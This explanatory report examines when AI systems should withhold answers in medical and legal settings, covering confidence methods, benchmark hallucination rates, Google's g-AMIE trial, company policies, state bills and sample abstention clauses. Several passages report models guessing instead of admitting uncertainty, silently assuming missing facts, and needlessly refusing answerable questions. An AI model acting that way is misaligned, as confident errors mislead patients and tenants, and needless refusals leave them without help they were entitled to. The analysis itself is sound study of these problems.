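Suppose a hospital wants a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one for 90% of patients, and it has 99 past cases with known diagnoses. For each case, it subtracts the probability the model assigned to the right diagnosis from 1. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and finds the 90th, which is, say, 0.85. This means that in 90 of the 99 cases, the model assigned the right diagnosis a probability of at least 15%. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

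The guarantee works because, if a new patient comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and if it is, her set contains the right diagnosis. If the model's probabilities are poor, the sets get larger, but the guarantee still holds.

The hospital could let the system answer when the set contains one diagnosis and refer the patient to a doctor when the set contains several. If the model gives pneumonia 90% and no other diagnosis more than 6%, the system would answer. If it gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20% and a blood clot 10%, the set would contain pneumonia and heart failure, so the system would refer the patient.

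Conformal prediction limits the error rate across all the sets, whereas selective risk is the error rate among only the answers the system gives. The system's answers can therefore be right less than 90% of the time even when the guarantee holds. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis, which the system gives as its answer, and 300 get a set with several. The guarantee allows about 100 sets to miss the right diagnosis, and all of them could be among the 700. The system would then be wrong in about 14% of the cases it answered.

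The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of patient. If the sets contained the right diagnosis for 95% of 800 adults but only 70% of 200 children, the overall rate would still be 90%. A hospital that wants the guarantee to hold for children has to run the procedure separately on children's cases, and it needs enough of them to do so.

### How can a system estimate confidence in free text?

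All of these methods need a probability for each possible answer. A multiple-choice test lists those answers, but a doctor usually asks for a diagnosis in prose and a lawyer for a memo.

A model's token probabilities are a poor basis for deciding when to withhold an answer because they measure how likely a particular wording is. "Pneumonia" and "a lung infection, most likely pneumonia" give the same diagnosis, but the model divides the probability between them. Users may also be unable to see these probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its study because the company did not reveal their token probabilities.

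Asking the model how confident it is takes almost no effort, but the confidence it reports is unreliable. Machcha and colleagues note that reported confidence is also hard to compare between models.

Developers can instead ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. If 18 of 20 answers say that a patient can safely take a drug, the agreement is 90%. The chance that the answer is right may differ, so a hospital would have to estimate it by counting how many answers to past questions with the same level of agreement were correct. A model that has learned something false may also give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

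Checking whether different models agree avoids some of these errors, but not the ones the models share. *Twin Worlds* (2026) reviews the research and lists this check, fine-tuning and uncertainty estimation as the main approaches to abstention. It adds that most of this work ignores how the documents supplied to a model influence its answer.

That omission matters for systems that search for evidence. Such a system could withhold its answer whenever the search finds too little, but this can leave many questions unanswered. Chanda and colleagues report that the retrieval software in the CORA dermatology system classified the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45.5% of questions. The check may also be too strict, because models often answer correctly from memory when the documents are insufficient.

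A long text needs more than one confidence score. If a memo makes 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 82% (0.99^20). The system can split the memo into claims and check each one against its source, which turns free text into a series of yes-or-no questions. It can then withhold a doubtful paragraph and keep the rest.

### Why do models guess?

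In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to how models first learn and partly to how developers grade them.

During initial training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. To avoid false statements, it would have to distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, but many isolated facts follow no pattern that it could use to do this. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that this leads to some errors even if the training data contain none. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three got both the title and the year wrong.

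Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who wants a high score will therefore prefer a model that always guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

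Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, proposes a different scoring system in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: one point for a right answer, none for expressing uncertainty, and a negative score for an error. The size of the penalty determines how cautious a model should be. If an error loses k points, guessing pays only when p − (1 − p)k > 0, or equivalently when:

p > k / (1 + k)

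With a one-point penalty for errors, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The hospital in the earlier example needs a threshold of 0.925, which would require a penalty of about 12 points. This marking scheme applies Chow's rule and has the same difficulty, because a test uses one penalty for errors while the harm from an error varies among a model's users.

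Popular tests have begun to penalise guessing, but only slightly. The testing company Artificial Analysis announced in October 2026 that its intelligence index gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding false answers a weight of 5%.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis also tests models' factual knowledge in fields that include health and law. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions, which the company has since revised. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that always guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer would score 100%, and one that always admits it doesn't know would score zero.

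Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's best model fell from 92% to 51% in September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so the later model guessed somewhat more. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

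These rates don't show how often a model's answers are wrong, because they leave out its correct answers. Combining them with the company's other published scores gives approximate coverage and selective risk. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides the scores for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The table counts partial answers as withheld.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
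|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but when it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of withholding one. It leads the company's overall ranking for this test, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. At the costs in the hospital example, Argon would be the better choice, at about 11,600 per 100 questions, including referrals, compared with 25,400 for Fable. If an error cost 200 instead of 2,000, Fable would be cheaper, at about 2,900 compared with 3,400 for Argon.

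Argon's result shows that a developer can train a capable model to say when it doesn't have an answer. Argon might still be less reliable with a patient's record, because detecting missing information in a record is a different task from detecting gaps in its own knowledge of obscure facts.

### Do models notice when something is missing?

Machcha and colleagues tested whether language models abstain when they should, using questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a collection of clinical reasoning questions. They had a language model remove details needed for the right answer, then let other models decline to answer. Even the accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best.

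Offering the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing crucial details did. A developer should therefore always give a model an explicit way to decline. But the models were partly responding to the format of the question, since removing a vital symptom hardly made them less certain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

Training models to reason has sometimes made them worse at withholding answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested models on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which examines how well legal tests represent people without lawyers. It also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed a value for a missing fact 41.1% of the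 time. A tenant who doesn't know that the date of a notice matters may leave it out of her question and have no reason to suspect that the model assumed one.

Demir's legal test is more recent, from October 2026. Each question gives a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, but the description of what that case decided is removed. The model has to choose the right description from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer.

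Five of the six language models usually picked a wrong description instead of "none". Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81.1% of these questions and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. The sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 37.8%. All six were small, cheap models using little or no reasoning, so the strongest models would probably do better. Firms that check thousands of citations may still prefer the cheaper models.

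Demir also tested four decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong description in 30.1% of the questions that had no correct description. But it chose "none" in 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct description, compared with 4.2% for Gemini. A lawyer using Jev would have to look up many citations that were fine.

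Combining models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while unnecessary checks rose from 3% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost of running the first. On these figures, the combination is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, which must be true of almost any court filing. A lawyer would still have to read the cases, because nearly one question in ten still produced a wrong citation.

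### What can't confidence detect?

A system's confidence depends on the information it has. Suppose 1,000 patients ask Doctronic to renew their levothyroxine, and recent blood tests show that 40 of them need a different dose. If the requests otherwise look alike, a perfectly calibrated system without access to the tests would have a confidence of 0.96 in every renewal. That exceeds the threshold of 0.925, so it would approve all 1,000, including the 40 for the wrong dose.

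No threshold can separate the 40 from the other patients. Raising it to 0.97 would refer all 1,000. Giving the software the test results would let it refer only the 40, which would save 74,000, or 74 per patient, at the costs used above. A hospital could compare that saving with the price of connecting the records. A poorly calibrated system may do even worse. Demir cites a study in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when it had no information relevant to the answer.

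A change in the population can also make confidence misleading. Suppose a model is calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have a certain disease, then used in a clinic where only 1% do. Sick patients show the same symptoms in both places, and so do healthy patients. When the model gives a 95% chance of disease, that means odds of 19 to 1. In the hospital, the odds before seeing any symptoms were 1 to 9, so the symptoms must have multiplied them by 171. In the clinic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 171 gives 171 to 99, a probability of only 63%.

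Software that looks for unusual cases might not help, because each of the clinic's patients could closely resemble someone in the hospital even though the proportions of different kinds of patients have changed. Conformal prediction would also lose its guarantee, since it assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. The clinic has to compare the model's confidence with its own patients' outcomes, including those of patients for whom the system answered alone, and recalibrate the model if they no longer match.

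Some questions have no right answer to which a model could assign a probability. A calibrated model may correctly predict that 95% of patients with a particular cancer and prognosis would choose chemotherapy, but this doesn't settle whether a given patient should have it, since she may be one of the 5%. More data would improve the prediction but would not give the model authority to choose for her.

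Researchers have begun to test whether models recognise subjective questions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a grading prompt that treats a response as appropriate abstention if it says that such a question has no single objective answer. But a system that treats a patient's choice about chemotherapy as a prediction would be confident enough to pass the confidence threshold for answering, so its developers need a written rule that forbids it to make that choice at any level of confidence.

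## How can a duty to abstain be written and tested?

A rule such as "the chatbot must not give medical advice" is too vague to enforce. A hospital and its software supplier could each blame the other for a breach, nobody would know whether reading out a leaflet counts as advice, and the patient might get no help at all. Before a regulator or court could apply a duty to abstain, it would need six parts:

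1. Who is bound: the developer, the organisation that offers the system, or the professional who uses it.
2. Tasks: what the system may not do on its own.
3. Triggers: the facts that oblige it to withhold an answer in a particular case.
4. Replacement: what it must do instead, including who receives the case and by when.
5. Exceptions: what it may, or must, still answer.
6. Measurement: how anyone can find out whether it complies.

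### Should the rule depend on the task or on confidence?

A task rule forbids certain kinds of answer, such as an individual diagnosis, regardless of the system's confidence. A confidence rule lets the system answer any question if its confidence is above a tested threshold.

A confidence rule misses errors that the system can't detect, such as renewing levothyroxine for a patient whose blood test it can't access. It would also let a system choose chemotherapy for a patient if the system could predict her choice well enough. A task rule can prevent both, but it treats easy and hard questions alike. A strict rule against interpreting symptoms would stop a system from telling a mother whether 39°C is a fever in her six-year-old, although the leaflet that came with her thermometer would probably tell her. A task rule also misses errors in permitted tasks. A chatbot that may only send reminders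 can still remind a patient to take the wrong dose if her record is out of date.

The forbidden task can also be hard to define. "You have a migraine" is a diagnosis. "Headaches with nausea and flashing lights are often migraines" is general information, but a patient who has just described those symptoms will take it as a diagnosis.

Most systems therefore need both a task rule and a confidence rule. The task rule suits decisions that are the patient's or client's to make, and decisions that depend on information the system never receives. The confidence rule suits the remaining questions.

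### How well does Google's g-AMIE withhold advice?

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built to interview patients under a rule that leaves all individual advice to a physician. Google tested it against clinicians who had to follow the same rule. The paper defines individual advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or referral.

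One part of g-AMIE takes the patient's history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses without revealing it, and asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the history so the patient can correct it. A second part, the guardrail, checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. A third part writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits the note and message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

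In the trial, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician early in their career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

g-AMIE withheld individual advice throughout 90% of its conversations. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 91.7% and physicians in 71.7%, though the physicians were used to giving advice and had no training in withholding it. With only 60 cases, g-AMIE's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

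None of g-AMIE's lapses was a definite breach. In one borderline case, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, before any supervisor had approved the plan, a physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that she would order blood tests and that adjusting the dose was important.

Only one evaluator judged whether each conversation broke the rule. When three people labelled advice in 100 earlier conversations, their agreement was 80%, so some apparent lapses and successes may reflect who did the grading. The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per turn. The earlier conversations averaged 13 turns. If lapses occurred independently, a system that kept 90% of conversations of that length free of advice would keep about 99.2% of its turns free of it (0.992^13 ≈ 0.90). A company could quote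 either figure, but the per-conversation figure is closer to what a patient experiences.

Withholding an answer from the patient did not ensure that she would get a better one from the physician. g-AMIE's note listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no training in the task and that experts disagree about what makes a good note.

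Reviewers needed the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who saw only the note would have had no reason to question that rating.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. If that held in practice, a clinic could handle about 17 patients in the time it now takes to see 10. But the reviewers complained that they had too few ways to contact patients or escalate their care. The definition of individual advice creates a similar difficulty because it includes referrals tailored to the patient. Read literally, it would stop the system from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

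Other systems hand cases over faster but take more staff time. The French health company Alan assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. Alan excludes high-risk conversations. ASHABot, which answers community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

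### What have AI companies written?

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule applies to users rather than the model. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and that it would keep helping people understand health and legal information. A patient who asks about her rash may therefore get a detailed answer, but a company that sold the same answer as a dermatology service would probably break the policy.

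Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, organisations that use its models to advise the public in high-risk fields, including law and health care, must have a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches the consumer. They must also disclose that they used AI. General wellness advice, for example on sleep or exercise, is exempt.

Anthropic's wording is clearer about who has to act and when, while OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" could mean a doctor who reads every answer or one who helped design the service. Neither policy sets a deadline for the professional's reply or a test that a customer's system must pass.

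### What have legislatures written?

Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy in August 2025, and a handful of states have since adopted similar restrictions, according to Route Fifty's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). The Illinois law, which is in force, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and record keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

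California's SB 903 took its title from the Illinois law and added detail. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), AI could not diagnose, recommend treatment, detect mental states or decide how urgently someone needed therapy unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. It could give a patient a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, but could not use the score to assess or advise the patient.

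The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, illustrates that distinction. Its nine questions are worth up to three points each, and a total of 10 to 14 conventionally indicates moderate depression. Software could have calculated a score of 13 and sent it to a therapist. But telling the patient that 13 means moderate depression would have been an assessment, so a professional would have had to approve it first, even though the patient could easily find the same scale online.

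This restriction is more serious at night. The ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. If a patient reported having them nearly every day, the bill would have let the software suggest discussing therapy with a licensed professional. It might not have let the software tell the patient to get help immediately, because that is advice about urgency. The bill needed an explicit exception for emergencies.

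A union complaint alleges that the health care provider Kaiser uses an online screening tool that turns multiple-choice answers about anxiety or depression into care recommendations so quickly that a professional is unlikely to have read them. Route Fifty found it unclear whether SB 903 would apply. The bill's final text seems to cover such a tool, because it defines triage as assessing symptoms to determine the urgency or appropriate level of care.

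SB 903 was unusually careful about who would be responsible for complying. An employer that required a tool would have had to make sure the tool complied, and a therapist could not have been disciplined for a violation caused solely by features outside her control. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) warned that several licensing boards might be unsure who should investigate a chatbot that claimed no particular profession. The final version of the bill would have let the head of the state's consumer affairs department decide.

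The bill was much weaker on measurement, because enforcement would have depended largely on complaints. The board expected about 150 more complaints a year and had already received one from a client whose therapist used AI to write notes after the client had declined. That client found out, but a patient who receives an unreviewed assessment may never suspect that software wrote it.

The state Senate passed SB 903 by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to the bill's breadth, including its requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, and that he invited further work on a narrower bill.

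New York's proposal began as a much broader task rule. The first Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave any medical or psychological advice, or any "substantive response" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. Users could have sued for damages, and companies could not have defended themselves by telling users that they were talking to a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The text covered chatbots even if they did not pose as licensed professionals, although the bill's Senate sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), presented it as a ban on those that did in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice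 Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

In May 2026 the sponsors narrowed the bill to match their description. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. The attorney general, rather than users, would enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A chatbot could probably still diagnose a patient if it called itself an AI rather than a doctor, so the bill no longer creates a general duty to abstain. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

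The narrower version, a duty limited to particular services such as a clinic's chatbot, may also be easier to defend in court. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to applying one requirement to all generative AI regardless of context, which might conflict with free-speech protections. A ban on substantive answers restricts speech more than a warning does, so a broad ban could face a stronger objection.

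| Rule | Who is bound | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Users and business customers | Tailored advice that requires a licence, without a professional | Revised October 2025 |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Organisations that advise the public | Unreviewed advice in high-risk fields | Revised September 2025 |
| Illinois law | Therapists and companies that offer therapy | AI therapy and therapeutic decisions | In force since August 2025 |
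| California's SB 903 | Therapy providers and their employers | Unreviewed assessment, triage and treatment advice | Vetoed September 2026 |
| New York's S7263-A | Chatbot operators | Impersonating a licensed professional | Sent to committee June 2026 |

### A sample clause for medication questions

The following clause is an illustration, not an existing law or policy. It applies to a pharmacy chain whose chatbot answers customers' questions.

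The duty binds the pharmacy chain, and employees are not liable for settings they cannot change. The chatbot must not tell a customer to start or stop a prescription medicine or change its dose, or say that a medicine is safe for that customer. It must also withhold an answer if its confidence is below the tested threshold, if it lacks a fact it needs, or if the customer is pregnant, is under 12, or has kidney or liver disease. In either case, it must send the full conversation and a summary to the pharmacist on duty, who replies within two hours. If nobody can, it must tell the customer and give the number of a service that is open. It may still quote the customer's label and the official leaflet, and may advise waiting before taking a new non-prescription medicine. If a customer describes signs of an emergency, it must immediately tell them to call emergency services. Two pharmacists independently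 grade 200 conversations a month, and the chain publishes the rates of unsafe answers, needless refusals and completed handoffs for each customer group.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner apixaban asks a chatbot whether he needs to take it with food. The leaflet answers the question, so the chatbot quotes it without involving a pharmacist.

He then asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, which is a borderline question. The chatbot may quote the leaflet's warning that taking ibuprofen with apixaban increases the risk of bleeding, but it must not decide whether that risk is acceptable for him. It advises him to keep following the label on his apixaban and to wait for the pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, which is a safe default because a sore knee can go untreated for two hours.

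If he adds that he has already taken ibuprofen for a week, that his stools are black and that he feels faint, he may be bleeding internally, and the chatbot must tell him to call emergency services before it does anything else. A chatbot that checked for emergencies only at the start of a conversation would miss this one.

### A sample clause for legal deadlines

This clause is also an illustration. It applies to a legal aid charity whose chatbot helps tenants facing eviction.

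A duty to abstain for a chatbot that helps tenants with court deadlines could be written as follows. The duty binds the charity that offers the chatbot. The chatbot must not tell a tenant that a calculated date is the final deadline, or that it is safe to wait, whenever the deadline depends on how or when the papers arrived, which court is involved, or what kind of claim it is. Instead, it must give the earliest deadline that could apply, list the missing facts, and send the case to a named lawyer, who replies at least two working days before that date. There are two exceptions. The chatbot may repeat a deadline printed on the court's own papers, and if the earliest possible deadline is less than three working days away, it must immediately explain how to file a response or ask for more time. To test the duty, a lawyer checks the date in every case the chatbot hands over, and the charity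 reports how many tenants received a reply in time and how many missed a deadline.

Suppose tenants have ten calendar days to respond after the papers arrive. In an easy case, the court's letter gives 15 March as the last day, and the chatbot repeats that date and shows the tenant where to find it.

In a borderline case, a tenant comes home on Sunday 7 March and finds papers that someone left at her door after she went away on Friday. The deadline could be 15, 16 or 17 March, depending on when the papers arrived. The chatbot tells her to work towards 15 March while a lawyer finds out. She may lose up to two days of preparation this way, but she could lose her home if she relied on 17 March and the deadline was earlier.

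If she first contacts the chatbot on the afternoon of 15 March, there is no time to wait for a lawyer. The chatbot explains how to file a short response or request more time before the court closes, and alerts the lawyer on duty. It doesn't need to judge whether she has a good defence.

### How can an organisation test the rule?

The test questions should come from real users where possible. Two professionals who haven't seen the system's reply label each question as one to answer, to hand over or to treat as urgent. If they disagree, the question belongs in a separate borderline group, because counting it as a clear failure would measure their disagreement as much as the system's performance. Testers should also press for an answer over several turns, as a worried patient would. The actors in g-AMIE's trial had instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis.

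A test on written questions can measure unsafe answers and needless refusals, but only a pilot with real staff can measure completed handoffs. Suppose a clinic's pilot receives 1,000 questions. Professionals decide that the system should answer 500 and hand over 400, and that the other 100 are urgent. The table leaves out the urgent questions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
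| Unsafe answers | Answers given to questions it should have handed over | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Needless refusals | Handoffs of questions it should have answered | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Completed handoffs | Handed-over questions that received a professional's reply in time | 330 of 440 (75%) |

If necessary and needless handoffs are completed at the same rate, only 285 of the 400 people who needed a professional heard from one in time, even though the clinic could announce that its system abstains correctly 95% of the time. Of the other 115, 20 got an answer from the system when it should have abstained, and 95 waited too long. Hiring another nurse to answer handoffs might therefore do more good than improving the model. Reducing needless refusals would also help, since they take up 60 places in the same queue.

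Urgent cases need their own pass mark, because a model with a good average score can still give a disastrous answer. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), from the health AI company John Snow Labs, tested 11 models, now superseded, on 690 difficult medical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The study also found that an automated grader scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out a necessary safety step. Clinicians should therefore grade every urgent case themselves. Even if all 100 urgent cases in the pilot went well, the true failure rate could still be 3% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the clinic would also need to run many simulated emergencies.

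Results can differ between groups even when the overall figures look acceptable. Feier and colleagues found that changing demographic details increased errors by 10 to 20% on tasks involving fairness. A clinic can test for this by changing the age, ethnicity or sex in questions where that should not affect the answer. It should also compare refusals and handoffs across groups. If the system needlessly refuses 40 of 400 questions from fluent English speakers and 20 of 100 from everyone else, the overall rate is 12%, but the rate is 10% for the first group and 20% for the second. If the nurse who takes the handoffs speaks only English, the second group will also wait longer for a useful reply.

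The clinic should set its pass marks before it sees the results, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the clinic changes its staffing. A model update can increase unsafe answers, and a vacant nursing post can disrupt handoffs.

### What if there is nobody to take the case?

Abstention can harm people who have no doctor or lawyer. According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Without a chatbot's answer, many of them would have no answer at all. This is a strong objection to a blanket duty to abstain, and calling the refusal a referral does not address it.

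Whether a handoff helps depends on how many people actually reach a professional. Let f be the share who do, q the professional's accuracy, g the accuracy of people left to decide for themselves, and p the system's accuracy. Counting all errors equally, a handoff leads to more right decisions than an answer only if:

fq + (1 − f)g > p

Suppose professionals are right 95% of the time and people on their own are right 50% of the time. If the system would be right 90% of the time, handing the question to a professional is better only if at least 89% of people actually reach one. If the system would be right only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to about 23%. A service with few staff should therefore save its handoffs for the questions its system handles worst.

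The same calculation gives companies an incentive to employ too few professionals, because they could then use their own low completion rate to justify answering everything. A law could prevent this by requiring a minimum completion rate from any company that sells a clinical or legal service. It could be more lenient towards a free service in a place where nobody else offers help. Poorer people would still get less human attention than richer ones, which is unfair, but refusing to answer them would not improve their access to a doctor.

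A system that withholds its conclusion can usually still give a safe partial answer. The answer starts with any danger signs and what to do about them immediately. It then gives the general rule and its source, such as a medicine's leaflet or the court's published instructions, and states which question remains unanswered and which facts would settle it. It recommends the safest interim step, if there is one, and names an open service that the person can afford. It also includes a short summary to show whoever helps next, so that a tenant who reaches a free legal clinic ten minutes before it closes doesn't have to start over.
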